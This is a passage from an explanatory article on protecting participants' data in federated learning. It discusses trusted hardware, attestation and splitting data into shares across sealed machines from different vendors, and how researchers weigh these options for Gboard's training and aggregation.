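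They also argue that privacy holds as long as either the hardware or the rest of the platform is uncompromised. An outsider who discovers a flaw in the chip still has to break into the servers, and a dishonest employee who can change the server software still has to get past the chip's protections. This protects against intruders and individual employees, but it is much weaker against a company that designs the system, operates it and owns the data centre, because the company could attack its own hardware without participants noticing.

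### Splitting the data between sealed machines

Multiparty computation could reduce the dependence on any one chip. A participant could split its data into random shares, as before, and send them to sealed machines with processors from different manufacturers, in data centres run by different companies. An attacker who broke into one machine would get only one share, which is useless on its own.

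The hardware would also help the multiparty computation. The faster versions assume that every server follows the protocol, and attestation lets participants check that the servers run the right program instead of pooling their shares.

Eichner and colleagues think the ledger and the program that adds up contributions are the parts best suited to this combination, because efficient protocols already exist for similar tasks. Daly and colleagues do not include the combination in their plans for the Gboard system. Splitting the ledger would not protect the machines that train Gboard's models. They have to decrypt the training text, so an attacker who broke one of them could read whatever text it was processing. Preventing this would mean running the training as a multiparty computation, which is far slower. If phones uploaded shares of their updates instead, the sealed machines would only have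 to clip them, add them up and apply the noise.
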